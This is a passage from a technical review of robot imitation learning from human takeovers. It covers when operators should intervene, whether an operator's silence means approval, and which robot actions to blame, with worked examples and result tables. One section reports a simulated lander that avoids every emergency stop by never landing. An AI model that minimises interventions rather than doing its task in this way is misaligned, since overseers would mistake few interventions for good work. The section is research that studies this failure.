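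The data sets were the same size, so the late corrections must have been less useful on average. But it isn't clear whether size means the number of expert actions or the number of interventions. If it means actions, and late rescues take longer, the high-delay data set would contain fewer separate incidents. Some of its disadvantage could then come from a lack of variety, which collecting more data would fix.

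More data might make delay less harmful. Zhu and colleagues note that all the methods they tested can easily approach the expert's performance on Humanoid given enough interventions, so they limited their main Humanoid comparison to 150 interventions. On this task, delay may mostly slow learning and increase the number of interventions needed, without limiting how good the policy eventually becomes. Zhu and colleagues also propose a learning method intended to correct for delay.

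This experiment can't show the downside of taking over too early, because the expert always waits for some error to build up, even when collecting the low-delay data set.

### How much error to tolerate

Spencer and colleagues included an expert that takes over too readily. In a simulation of their small car, a program scored each action the learner chose, using hand-tuned costs. The program took control when the cost exceeded a threshold and returned it when the cost fell below the threshold again. The team tried thresholds of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and measured the learner's error after 200 time steps.

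An intermediate threshold worked best, with low error for the learner and little work for the expert. With a very low threshold, the expert stepped in at the slightest fault, so the learner had few chances to make mistakes and visit new states, and the expert had to supply more actions. If you keep lowering the threshold, the expert is eventually always in control, which is behavior cloning. With a very high threshold, the expert almost never stepped in, so the learner got neither corrections nor demonstrations.

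The lenient expert in the car experiment did badly for a different reason than the late expert on Humanoid. Zhu and colleagues gave every policy the same amount of expert data, so their result concerns the quality of late corrections. In the car experiment, a higher threshold also reduced the number of corrections, so the lenient expert might have done better if it had supervised until it had provided as many actions as the others.

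The threshold also affected when the expert handed back control. A strict expert takes over sooner and keeps control longer, because it waits for the car to meet a higher standard before handing back. So the experiment compares styles of supervision, not just takeover timing.

Unlike HG-DAgger, Spencer and colleagues' method also learns from the times when the expert doesn't step in, and it treats much of the driving before a takeover as good enough. A lenient expert could therefore train it to accept bad driving. HG-DAgger doesn't train on those stretches, so a lenient expert would give it fewer corrections but wouldn't teach it that the bad driving was acceptable. The best threshold for taking over could be different for HG-DAgger.

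### Putting the results on one timeline

At first sight the drawer and Humanoid experiments disagree. Success at the drawer task rose as takeovers came later, while performance on Humanoid fell. But "later" refers to the start of the run in the drawer experiment and to the learner's errors in the Humanoid experiment. Measuring everything from the start of the error removes the conflict:

| Experiment | What the team varied | Takeovers relative to the error | Result |
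| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, drawer | Step at which the expert takes over | From long before it to about when it begins | Waiting helps |
| Zhu and colleagues, Humanoid | Accumulated error before the takeover | After it begins | Waiting hurts |
| Spencer and colleagues, small car | Cost that the expert tolerates | From before any serious error to long after it | A middle setting works best |

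The first row covers the drawer experiment up to step 80 and assumes that the policy starts to go wrong around then. This seems likely because the changed object affects the grasp, which comes after the drawer is open. But the peak near the start of the error is a reconstruction from three tasks with three different learning methods, so it is not a sound basis for deciding how many seconds an operator should wait.

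The effect of a late takeover also depends on the type of error. A robot that hovers above a can is in much the same position after ten seconds as after one, so an operator who takes over late loses time but can still record an equally good example of how to reach down and grasp the can. When a car is drifting toward the edge of the road, however, the correction the driver needs to make changes every second. People commonly wait when a robot stalls, and this may therefore harm the data less than the Humanoid results suggest.

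Simulated experts may hide some of the harm of taking over late. Zhao and colleagues assume that their program can complete the task from any state in which it takes over, but a person might fail to catch a falling cup or steer out of a skid. Even in the corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded on simulated manipulation tasks, the human's action was often no better than the robot's. If people make more mistakes during difficult rescues, late takeovers would produce worse labels as well as fewer useful ones, a decline that simulated experts don't reproduce.

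### Evidence from real operators

No published study seems to have assigned real operators to take over early or late and then compared the resulting policies when trained on equal amounts of data. Several studies provide indirect evidence.

The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) uses extended reality to show operators the robot's proposed motion in the actual workspace, so they can take over before it makes an error they see coming. This is useful for policies that output action chunks because, without the preview, the robot may carry out part of a bad chunk before the operator can see anything is wrong.

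The system also keeps the motion the robot proposed but didn't carry out, and pairs it with the operator's correction from the same state. The data can therefore include a mistake that an early takeover prevented. But the preview gives operators more information as well as more time, so if policies trained on these takeovers did better than policies trained on ordinary ones, timing might not be the only reason.

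The preview also weakens the argument for waiting in the budget example. An operator who steps in before an error would otherwise be guessing that the run will fail, but the preview lets them leave the robot alone when the proposed motion looks right and take over when it doesn't.

Tang and Zhi compared manual and automatic switching on a real two-armed robot. After two rounds of corrections, the average success rate over seven tasks was 68.6% with manual switching and 80.0% with automatic switching. Operators also spent less time in control with automatic switching, about 123 seconds per task instead of 180. Tang and Zhi argue that operators sometimes keep control after the recovery is complete, which adds states that the policy already handles. This explanation covers only when operators hand back control, but the software also chose when they took over, so the comparison can't show how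 much each decision contributed to the difference.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) has a larger set of human corrections, with 3,585 from 120 people, who stepped in at all stages of the robot's movement. The study uses the timing of a correction to infer which goal the person had in mind, and finds that this helps most with early corrections. But the participants chose when to step in, and they probably corrected obvious mistakes early and subtle ones late. Comparing a policy trained on the early corrections with one trained on the late ones therefore wouldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the type of mistake.

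*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that intervention timing significantly affected how well training converged on a real robot. Under its written procedure, if the robot goes badly off course, for example by wandering away from the trash bin it should approach, the operator lets it continue until time runs out. After five failed attempts in a row, the operator takes over at the start of the next attempt and demonstrates the whole task.

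This would be bad advice for HG-DAgger. A reinforcement learning system can learn from a failed attempt because its reward signal distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, but HG-DAgger would get no training data from an attempt in which the operator never stepped in. The best time to take over therefore depends on what the learning algorithm can use. According to the paper, operators also can't follow the procedure strictly in practice. An experiment that assigns people to early and late takeovers would need to record when they actually took over, because some people assigned to take over early would do so late.

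*FailPoint-X* (2026) provides some of the tools for such an experiment. It is a benchmark of human recoveries from one fixed policy's failures, and it stores the failure states so that researchers can restore them. If a team also stored states from shortly before each failure, it could start different operators at different points in the same run. One person might take over as the gripper begins to miss the cup, another a second later, and a third after the cup has tipped over.

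The team could then train copies of the same policy on equal numbers of actions from each group. *FailPoint-X* also points out that a policy may improve just because it trains for longer, so the experiment would need one more copy, trained for the same number of updates on the existing demonstrations alone, to show whether the takeovers taught the policy anything.

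## Does an operator's silence mean approval?

An operator's silence is weak evidence that the robot's actions were acceptable unless the operator would have caught most of the bad ones. HG-DAgger avoids the issue by discarding everything the robot did on its own, which can be most of a recording. Other researchers have kept this data and used it to train policies that were better in some respects. Some of them rely on implicit approval, which means they take a lack of intervention as a sign that the robot was doing well enough.

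### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer and colleagues based their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), on this idea. The robot may act differently than the operator would, as long as it stays in the good-enough region from their theoretical analysis.

Suppose a small car drives itself for 50 steps, and then the operator takes over and steers for 10. EIL sorts these 60 pairs of states and actions by when they happened:

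- The robot's first 35 pairs are good enough, because the operator let them pass.
- The robot's last 15 pairs are bad, because they led to the takeover.
- The operator's 10 pairs are intervention pairs, which the policy should copy.

HG-DAgger would train only on the last 10.

EIL can give a pair two labels. If the operator takes over in a bad spot, EIL can also mark the first few intervention pairs as bad. For example, a hard turn may be the best action next to a wall, even though the car shouldn't have been there.

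From these labels, EIL learns a function Q(x, a), the estimated cost of taking action a in state x. Lower is better here, unlike in the takeover models, where Q stood for reward. The policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each label puts a constraint on Q:

1. For a good-enough pair, Q(x, a) ≤ B.
2. For a bad pair, Q(x, a) > B.
3. For an intervention pair, Q(x, a) < Q(x, a′) for every other action a′.

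B is the boundary between good enough and bad. The team set it to zero, since its exact value makes no difference.

No choice of Q may satisfy all the constraints at once, so training penalizes each violation by its size:

good-enough loss = max(0, Q(x, a) − B)

bad loss = max(0, B − Q(x, a))

intervention loss = sum over the other actions a′ of max(0, Q(x, a) − Q(x, a′))

total loss = good-enough losses + bad losses + λ × intervention losses

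With B at zero, a good-enough action with an estimated cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, while one with a cost of −0.2 adds nothing. If the operator's action has a cost of 0.3 and the alternatives cost 0.1 and 0.6, the intervention loss is 0.2. The experiments set λ (lambda), the weight on the intervention losses, to 1. With a very large λ, these losses outweigh the other two and EIL becomes HG-DAgger.

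In EIL, an operator's silence therefore means only that the action's cost has to stay below the boundary. The policy can still choose a different action with a lower cost.

### What the small car learned

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step, the policy chose among 64 short paths by scoring features such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. Each path extended 15 steps ahead, or about three meters. The car had usually been heading toward a bad spot for about 15 steps before it got there, so the team labeled the 15 steps before each takeover as bad.

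One human expert supervised the car as it learned a sharp right turn. All the methods started from the same very poor settings and one full demonstration:

| Method | Expert actions needed to avoid collisions | All recorded actions by then | Jerkiness after 24 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavior cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
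| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

EIL needed 39% more expert actions than HG-DAgger and twice as much driving to stop colliding. But its final policy was 38% less jerky, and not much jerkier than the human's driving. Spencer and colleagues attribute the smoother driving to labels that HG-DAgger lacks. EIL learned from smooth stretches where the expert did not intervene, and it learned to avoid the swerves that came before takeovers.

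The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from approval and how much from the bad labels, because the team only compared using both with using neither. A conference reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper also said the comparison might be unfair, because HG-DAgger had fewer samples. That objection matters less for jerkiness, because the team measured it after 24 rounds for every method, though the number of expert actions may still have differed.

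In simulation, EIL also beat HG-DAgger on the number of expert actions. The simulated expert applied a fixed cost threshold, so its silence was a completely reliable sign of approval. The human expert was probably more reliable than most operators, because Spencer and colleagues had told this person to intervene as consistently as possible and to judge the car by collisions and jerkiness. This person's silence therefore meant that the driving was smooth enough, which may not be true of an operator who only cares about crashes.

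### Copying the robot's unopposed actions

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* introduced Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), a method that depends less on silence meaning approval. IWR trains the policy to copy both the operator's actions and the robot's own unopposed ones, so that the new policy stays close to the old one. A policy trained only on the operator's actions can change a lot from one round to the next and then make new mistakes that no correction covers. A policy that stays close to the old one keeps reaching the places where the operator's corrections apply.

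Without some adjustment, the robot's actions could outweigh the operator's in training. IWR draws half of its training samples from the robot's actions and half from the operator's. In a data set with 9,000 robot actions and 1,000 human ones, each human action therefore counts nine times as much as a robot action.

The team tested IWR with a simulated robot arm, which operators controlled by moving a smartphone. In one task the arm threaded a rod through a ring, and in the other it put a pod into a coffee machine and closed the lid. One operator supervised the threading and three supervised the coffee task. Each began with 30 demonstrations and then did three rounds of interventions, supplying about the same number of human actions for each method. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

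| Training | Threading | Coffee machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial demonstrations | 58.0 | 52.0 |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7 | 64.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| IWR | 87.3 | 87.5 |

To check whether IWR did better only because its policies led to better recordings, the team also trained different methods on the same recordings. On the threading data collected for HG-DAgger, HG-DAgger's success rate was 75.3%. The rate was 80.0% when training also used the robot's actions, and 87.3% when it also gave the human's actions extra weight. Both changes seem to have helped, but each figure is an average of only three training runs, whose results varied by several points.

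This is good evidence that HG-DAgger discards useful data, but weaker evidence that the operators approved of what the robot did. Training a policy to copy its own actions mostly leaves it unchanged, which can stabilize training even if nobody was watching. The team also recorded completed tasks, so the unopposed actions came from runs that ended well, which is a reason to trust them apart from the operator's silence.

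Copying the robot's own actions can also weaken a correction. IWR keeps the robot's last actions before a takeover in its training data, while EIL would label them as bad. Suppose that at one spot half of the training samples show the robot going straight and half show the operator turning by 10 degrees. IWR minimizes the squared error, so it learns a 5-degree turn, which may be too small to clear the obstacle. EIL's labels avoid this conflict. But EIL compares each of the operator's actions with all the alternatives, so it needs a fixed list of actions like the car's 64 paths, while IWR works with the continuous movements of an arm.

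### How much evidence silence provides

Operators also stay silent for reasons other than approval. They may be watching another robot, or they may have seen the problem and be waiting to see whether the robot recovers. In their tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues set the reference time for an intervention at 10 seconds after the robot got stuck, so an operator who followed it exactly would be silent through 10 seconds of failure.

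Some errors are hard to see. Someone watching a robot fold cloth on video may not notice that the gripper has pinched two layers. Other errors, such as a slightly crooked fold, are visible but too small to be worth taking over for. If operators react mainly to stalled progress, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found, they will not respond to many single bad actions.

Bayes' rule shows how much these missed errors matter. Let p be the share of the robot's actions that are acceptable and d the share of bad actions that the operator catches. Assume for now that the operator never interrupts an acceptable action. Then

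probability that an unopposed action is acceptable = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − d))

The table gives the result for four invented cases:

| Acceptable actions overall | Operator catches 80% of bad actions | Operator catches 30% of bad actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 97.8% | 92.8% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 58.8% |

If a robot takes 1,000 actions and 900 are acceptable, an operator who catches 80 of the 100 bad ones leaves 20 among the 920 unopposed actions. An operator who catches only 30 leaves 70 among 970. About 93% of the unopposed actions are then acceptable, but 90% of all the robot's actions already were, so the second operator's silence raises the probability that an action is acceptable by less than three percentage points.

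The bottom row is closer to what happens when the robot meets an unfamiliar garment or a board that someone has moved. The policy has the most to learn from labels in these situations, but implicit approval is also least reliable there. With the less attentive operator, about 41% of the unopposed actions are bad.

Unnecessary takeovers weaken the evidence further. If the operator also interrupts a share f of the acceptable actions, silence multiplies the odds that an action is acceptable by

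(1 − f) / (1 − d)

If an operator interrupts 80% of bad actions and no good ones, silence raises the odds that an action was good fivefold. If the operator also interrupts 40% of good actions, silence raises those odds threefold. If the operator interrupts good and bad actions equally often, silence doesn't change the odds.

The same silence can also be counted many times. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second and repeats one questionable movement for a second, and the operator has a 30% chance of catching each bad action. If the ten silences were independent, they would raise the probability that the movement is acceptable from 50% to 97%. But an operator who is looking away misses all ten actions, so treating the silences as independent would turn a second of distraction into strong evidence of approval.

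### Silence as a choice

A robot could interpret silence by considering what else the operator might have done. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behavior as choices from a set of options, which the person tends to make in favor of the option with the higher reward. One of their examples is an off switch, where the options are to turn the robot off or do nothing. In their model,

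probability of doing nothing = exp(β × r(continue)) / (exp(β × r(continue)) + exp(β × r(stop)))

Here r(continue) is the reward if the robot carries out its planned motion, and r(stop) is the reward if it stays where it is. The number β (unrelated to DAgger's β) describes how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the person rates its plan 2 points better or 2 points worse than stopping. If β is 1, the person has an 88% chance of staying silent in the first case and a 12% chance in the second, so silence favors the first case by about 7.4 to 1. If β is 0.5, the ratio falls to 2.7 to 1. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, so silence is not evidence for either case.

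Jeon and colleagues note that people might also weigh their own effort. If the effort of pressing the switch counts as a 3-point penalty, the person would stay silent 73% of the time even when the robot's plan is worse than stopping, and 99% of the time when it is better. Silence is then only 1.4 times as likely when the plan is better as when it is worse. An operator who lets a crooked fold pass is in this situation.

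The robot also has to guess which options the person had in mind, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong conclusion about what the person wants. Most operators can watch for two more seconds and then decide, but the formula leaves out this option. Their silence applies only to those two seconds, while the formula treats it as a judgment of the robot's whole planned motion.

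Jeon and colleagues tested a related assumption in simulation. A simulated person could either turn a robot off or correct its path, and the robot treated the choice between the two as extra evidence about the goal. This helped when the person chose deliberately, but it left the robot with a much less accurate idea of the goal when the person chose at random. The researchers conclude that it is safer not to treat the choice as evidence when people choose poorly. The experiment didn't include silence as an option, but treating an inattentive operator's silence as deliberate carries the same risk.

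### What silence means to different people

Even attentive people can mean different things by saying nothing. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked volunteers to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The team classified each training session by when the trainer usually gave feedback:

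| Feedback that the trainer usually gave | Sessions | What silence suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards and punishments | 93 | Little |
| Rewards only | 125 | The move was wrong |
| Punishments only | 6 | The move was right |
| Almost none | 3 | Little |

Silence meant approval in only 6 of the 227 sessions and disapproval in 125. If a trainer stays silent after 10% of right moves and 90% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability that a move was right from 50% to 10%.

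Some of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where trainers often give treats and avoid punishment. The team also ran studies with paid online participants, most of whom used both rewards and punishments. But giving only punishments was still rare, occurring in 4 of 519 sessions in the first three of those studies.

The results don't carry over directly to human gating, because a robot's operator has no reward button and can only take over or stay silent. Silence is therefore more likely to mean approval than it was with the dog. But the results suggest that people don't naturally limit their feedback to mistakes. An operator who hasn't been told how the system uses silence may sometimes take over from a robot that is doing fine, to demonstrate something useful.

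In the larger volunteer study, trainers also switched strategies between the first and second half in about 15% of sessions. Loftin and colleagues suggest that some who began with rewards alone added punishment once the dog was mostly right, to single out its remaining mistakes.

Assuming the wrong strategy can badly damage learning, so Loftin and colleagues' algorithm I-SABL infers the strategy from the trainer's behavior. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which move is right in some situations, the algorithm can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there, then use that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. With real trainers, it learned the complete behavior in significantly fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. The task had only 12 situations, with one right move in each, whereas a robot arm rarely encounters exactly the same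 situation twice.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

Even when an operator's silence is completely reliable, it means only that the robot did nothing worth stopping, and a robot can achieve that without doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show this with a simulated lander. The supervisor triggers an emergency stop when the lander descends too fast near the ground. The lander can avoid every stop by landing gently or by staying away from the ground. A policy trained with RLIF, which learns only to avoid interventions, stayed in the air.

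Pronovost and colleagues call a way of intervening informative if every policy that minimizes interventions also does the task well. They measure this by the largest difference in reward between two such policies. Suppose a safe landing earns 100, hovering forever earns 0, and the supervisor steps in for neither. The difference is then at least 100, and a robot can avoid interventions and still fail the task. If the supervisor instead stepped in whenever the robot took any action but the best one, only the best policy would avoid interventions, and the difference would be zero. However, the supervisor would then work almost as hard as DAgger's expert.

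Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), uses an earlier policy, such as one produced by behavior cloning, as an added source of information about the goal. Training starts from that policy and penalizes both interventions and departures from it. If the earlier policy steered toward a landing, the penalty for departures encourages the new one to do the same. RIFT improved the policy across a range of supervisors, while RLIF did well only when the interventions were highly informative.

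These experiments used emergency stops without corrective actions, which is the hardest version of the problem. EIL also copies what the operator does after taking over, which can show the robot what to aim for. The lander example is still a reason not to judge a policy by how rarely people interrupt it.

### When the inference holds

Silence is good evidence of acceptable behavior when the operator is watching closely, can see the faults that matter, and can take over quickly with little effort. One person supervising one slow folding robot at close range may meet these conditions. Random spot checks, which can estimate a policy's error, can also test whether silence meant approval. The operator judges again, from video, randomly chosen moments when they didn't intervene. If they reject 7% of them, roughly 7% of the actions that training would treat as approved are bad, not counting faults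 that don't show on the video.

The operator's standard also has to stay reasonably constant. Another reviewer of Spencer and colleagues' paper pointed out that people judge behavior by how good the robot currently is, so they may later reject something they once let pass. EIL keeps its labels from every round, so clumsy driving that the operator allowed in the first round still counts as good enough in the tenth. Discarding older stretches where the operator didn't intervene would reduce this problem but leave less data to learn from.

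The moments just before a takeover need separate treatment, because the operator may already have been unhappy with the robot. EIL labels the robot's actions in a fixed window before each takeover as bad, but if the operator takes longer than that to react, some of the robot's worst actions count as approved.

Silence is much less informative when an operator supervises many robots at once. An operator who divides their attention equally among eight robots watches each one an eighth of the time, so they would catch at most about 12.5% of brief errors. If 90% of the robots' actions are acceptable, an unopposed action then has a 91.1% chance of being acceptable, barely above the original 90%. It then makes more sense to keep the robots' actions only to stabilize training, as IWR does, and to judge their quality by whether the task succeeded.

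## Which robot actions should be blamed for a takeover?

A takeover shows that something went wrong, but not when. The action that caused the trouble may have come a moment or ten seconds before the operator took control. HG-DAgger doesn't need to identify that action because it discards everything the robot did on its own. A method that learns from the robot's actions needs a way to sort them into those to avoid, those to keep and those to leave out. Leaving out the doubtful ones is the cautious choice. Doing better requires information beyond the time of the takeover, such as the operator's own account of how late they were, or many other runs through the same situation.

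### A fixed window before the takeover

The simplest rule is to blame the same number of steps before every takeover. EIL does this by marking the last part of the robot's stretch as bad. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes a system called Sirius that uses a milder version. Sirius gives the 15 robot actions before each takeover zero weight in training, so the policy neither copies them nor learns to avoid them. When the team treated those 15 actions like any other robot actions, the policy did worse on two simulated assembly tasks.

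The number 15 came from the reaction time of the Sirius team's operator, which averaged about 2 seconds, or roughly 15 robot actions. But takeovers can be much slower. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, one participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. At Sirius's pace, that is 75 to 150 actions, so a 15-action window would cover only the time when the robot was already stuck and would miss the turn that took it into the wall.

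An invented example shows both ways of getting the window wrong. Assume that every action from the robot's first error to the takeover is faulty and that every earlier action is sound:

| Takeover delay | 15-action window | 30-action window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 actions | Blames 10 sound actions | Blames 25 sound actions |
| 15 actions | Exactly right | Blames 15 sound actions |
| 40 actions | Misses 25 faulty actions | Misses 10 faulty actions |

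If the operator takes over 40 actions after the first error, both windows miss that error, which is the one the policy most needs to unlearn. A window that is too long also does harm in EIL, where it teaches the robot to avoid good actions, but in Sirius it only wastes some data.

Even knowing the exact delay wouldn't be enough to tell which actions to blame. Once a car is skidding, the robot may steer as well as anyone could, and the operator will still take over. Zhu and colleagues also point out that some unsafe actions occur in runs where nobody takes over.

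### Leaving out the doubtful actions

Some teams leave a gap between the actions they blame and the actions they accept. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses takeovers as labels to train a separate network that detects when a two-armed sandwich-making robot is going wrong. The failure label starts 1.5 seconds before the takeover. The network doesn't train on the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover, when nobody knows whether the robot was already failing.

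With these labels added to a set of mistakes that people had marked by hand, the detector flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator took over, up from 35% at the same rate of false alarms. The median warning came 2.4 seconds before the takeover. But Sa and colleagues also report that the detector lags the actual failure by several seconds, so it can be faster than the operator and still be too late to identify the action that caused the problem.

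The team then used the detector to choose training data for the sandwich policy. The baseline was IWR, which keeps all the robot's actions. A filtered version dropped the robot actions that the detector flagged in runs with takeovers. The filtered version completed 17 of 20 sandwiches and the baseline completed 14, a difference that Sa and colleagues say is within noise. The baseline also reached four times for an ingredient it had already placed, which the filtered version never did. The starting policy hadn't done this either, so training on the unfiltered recordings may have introduced the error.

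A method can also blame the wrong actions if it judges them by how the run ended. Suppose a robot knocks over a bag, the operator sets it upright, and the robot finishes the task. Labeling the whole run a success rewards the robot for knocking over the bag. If the robot fails later, labeling the whole run a failure penalizes the operator's correction. In *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore use the outcome to label only what the robot did after the last takeover. They leave its earlier actions without a success or failure label and train the policy to imitate the operator's actions.

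On all three two-armed tasks, the method had the highest success rate of the five compared, at 60%, 78% and 22%, with equal amounts of online training. Besides the labeling rule, the method also changed how training weighted each action, so the comparison can't show how much the labeling rule contributed.

The system in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* doesn't blame any actions from before the takeover. Its bad examples are motions that the policy proposes while the operator is in control. If the operator hands back control after checking the latest proposal, the system counts that proposal as accepted and doesn't use it as a bad example. The system compares each proposal with what the arm did from the same moment, so the operator's reaction time doesn't matter. But after a late takeover, the comparisons all start after the original mistake, so they can't teach the robot to avoid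 it.

### Asking the operator how late they were

Zhu and colleagues developed Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) to extract information from the steps before a takeover, where it is unclear which actions were at fault. LfDI builds on their accumulated-error model, in which the operator steps in only after the robot's accumulated error over the last w steps exceeds a threshold α. If α is known for a takeover, it gives the minimum error those steps must contain, but not which steps contain it.

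People are bad at giving exact numbers for this, so the operator chooses one of four levels after a takeover:

1. The robot made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a significant mistake, such as one that would cause a crash within 10 steps, or missed a clear opportunity to complete the task.
3. It was in a critical state, and the run would have ended without immediate help.
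4. It had already crashed, or the operator took over too late to save the run.

The operator can also do this after all the driving is finished. If nobody supervised a run, LfDI can still use it, and the software assigns level 4 to every crash.

LfDI uses the levels to compare w-step segments of driving. A segment's total error was above the operator's level if it ended in a takeover, and at or below that level if it didn't. So a segment that ended in a takeover must be worse than one that didn't if the operator's level was the same or higher during the takeover segment.

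Suppose segment A ended in a takeover when the operator's level was 3, and segment B had no takeover when the level was 2. Then A contains more than 3 units of error and B contains at most 2, so A is worse.

Suppose segment C ended in a takeover at level 1, and segment D passed without one at level 3. C contains more than 1 unit of error and D contains at most 3. D could be flawless, or it could contain 2.8 units while C contains 1.2. LfDI can't rank this pair, so it learns nothing from the comparison. It also can't rank two segments that both ended in takeovers, because the levels give only a minimum error for each.

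An operator who rates a takeover too low does no harm beyond leaving LfDI fewer segments to compare it with. Rating it too high can produce false rankings. So can assigning too low a level to a stretch without a takeover, because the robot may have made larger errors there than the level allows.

### From ranked segments to single actions

A ranking applies to a whole segment. To assign blame within the segment, LfDI trains a network that estimates a cost c(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and adds up the costs over the segment. Suppose one segment has 29 steps of ordinary cruising and one step in which the car cuts in front of a truck, and a second segment has 30 steps of cruising. If the first ended in a takeover and ranks as worse, raising the cost of cruising doesn't help, since both segments contain it, so the network has to raise the cost of cutting in.

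This works only if the harmless actions also appear in segments without takeovers. If the car always changed lanes just before it cut in, and never otherwise, the rankings couldn't separate the two.

The network turns the total costs of two segments, C_A and C_B, into a probability that A is worse:

P(A worse than B) = exp(C_A) / (exp(C_A) + exp(C_B))

For a pair in which A should rank as worse, the preference loss is

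preference loss = −ln P(A worse than B)

If A's cost is 2 and B's is 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Swapping the costs lowers the probability to 27% and raises the loss to 1.31. Training reduces the loss, so it raises A's cost and lowers B's.

Only the difference between the two totals matters. You could add 5 to the cost of every step and the preference loss would stay the same, because the segments are equally long. The network could therefore learn costs that rank the segments correctly but make no sense as numbers. LfDI limits this with a second loss, which uses the states where the operator was in control. It takes the operator's action a*, adds random noise n, and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise:

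noisy-expert loss = (c(s, a* + n) − |n|)²

An action that is 0.2 away from the operator's should therefore receive a penalty of 0.2, and the operator's own action should receive none. This assumes that the operator acted optimally, but Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the people they observed were far from optimal.

LfDI trains the cost network on a weighted sum of the two losses, with a penalty on large network weights. It then trains the policy from scratch on

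policy loss = c(s, π(s))² + |π(s) − a*|²

again with a penalty on large weights. Here π(s) is the policy's action. The second term is ordinary imitation and applies only where the operator acted. The first applies to every recorded state, so the policy also gets guidance for the stretches that HG-DAgger discards. At a spot where cutting in costs 0.8 and staying in the lane costs 0.1, the first term is 0.64 for one and 0.01 for the other.

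### Results on simulated roads

Zhu and colleagues had human experts supervise a simulated car in three settings. In Highway, the car had to get as far as possible in 500 steps of four-lane traffic. In Roundabout and Intersection, it had to reach a particular exit, which in Intersection meant turning left across traffic. A run ended if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

The comparison included two methods related to LfDI. One learned costs using only the noisy-expert loss. The other also used rankings, which the team collected by asking directly which of two segments was better. The team asked at least as many of these questions as there were takeovers.

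| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Direct questions | 513 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Noisy-expert loss only | 381 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
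| EIL, adapted | 130 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

LfDI was far better than HG-DAgger on Highway and somewhat better on Roundabout. On Intersection it completed the task no more often and terminated only slightly less often. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simulator limits completion there, because the other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the road. Highway also had the most takeovers, over 2,200, which gave LfDI more to learn from.

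Part of LfDI's advantage on Highway came from extra data, since it also trained on unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger can't use. Without those runs, LfDI's termination rate was 0.50, still well below HG-DAgger's 0.85.

It was also worth asking operators how late they had taken over. Before each run, the team gave the operator a target level of tolerance, and raised the target as the policy improved. When the team trained on these targets instead of the levels that operators later reported, the termination rate rose from 0.34 to 0.58. Operators evidently didn't keep to their targets, but training on the targets still gave a better result than HG-DAgger.

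LfDI needs both losses on Highway. The car terminated in 84% of runs with only the noisy-expert loss, and in 99% with only the ranking loss.

EIL's termination rate of 1.00 is weaker evidence about the original method, because Zhu and colleagues had to adapt it. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. EIL did badly when they blamed all 30 steps or treated everything outside the chosen window as good, so they settled on accepting only the states more than 30 steps before a takeover. Spencer and colleagues designed EIL for prompt takeovers and a fixed list of actions, but the simulated car had continuous steering and acceleration, and its operators were often late. The result shows that this version of EIL performs badly with late takeovers, as expected from its assumptions.

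On Humanoid, the walking task that Zhu and colleagues also used to study delay, LfDI had the highest average reward after 150 takeovers, at 3,863. The version with direct questions reached 3,739, a difference well within one standard deviation. An expert program made the corrections in this test, and the software had the exact value of its threshold. Nobody seems to have tested LfDI on a physical robot yet. The operator would then have to rate takeovers between other jobs, such as resetting the scene.

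### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Reinforcement learning can assign blame without asking the operator anything. In RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, the robot gets a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. The algorithm uses all the data, including the robot's own actions, to train a policy that collects as few penalties as possible.

The penalty is applied at one step, but the algorithm can also blame earlier actions. Suppose 10% of runs end in a takeover when the car is driving normally, and 90% do once it has veered toward a tree. With a penalty of 1 and no discount on later rewards, veering raises the expected penalty from 0.1 to 0.9. It therefore gets most of the blame, even if the takeover comes 30 steps later. The steps in between get little because they hardly change the odds. The algorithm doesn't need a preset window of steps to blame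 before each takeover, but it does need enough runs through similar states to estimate those odds.

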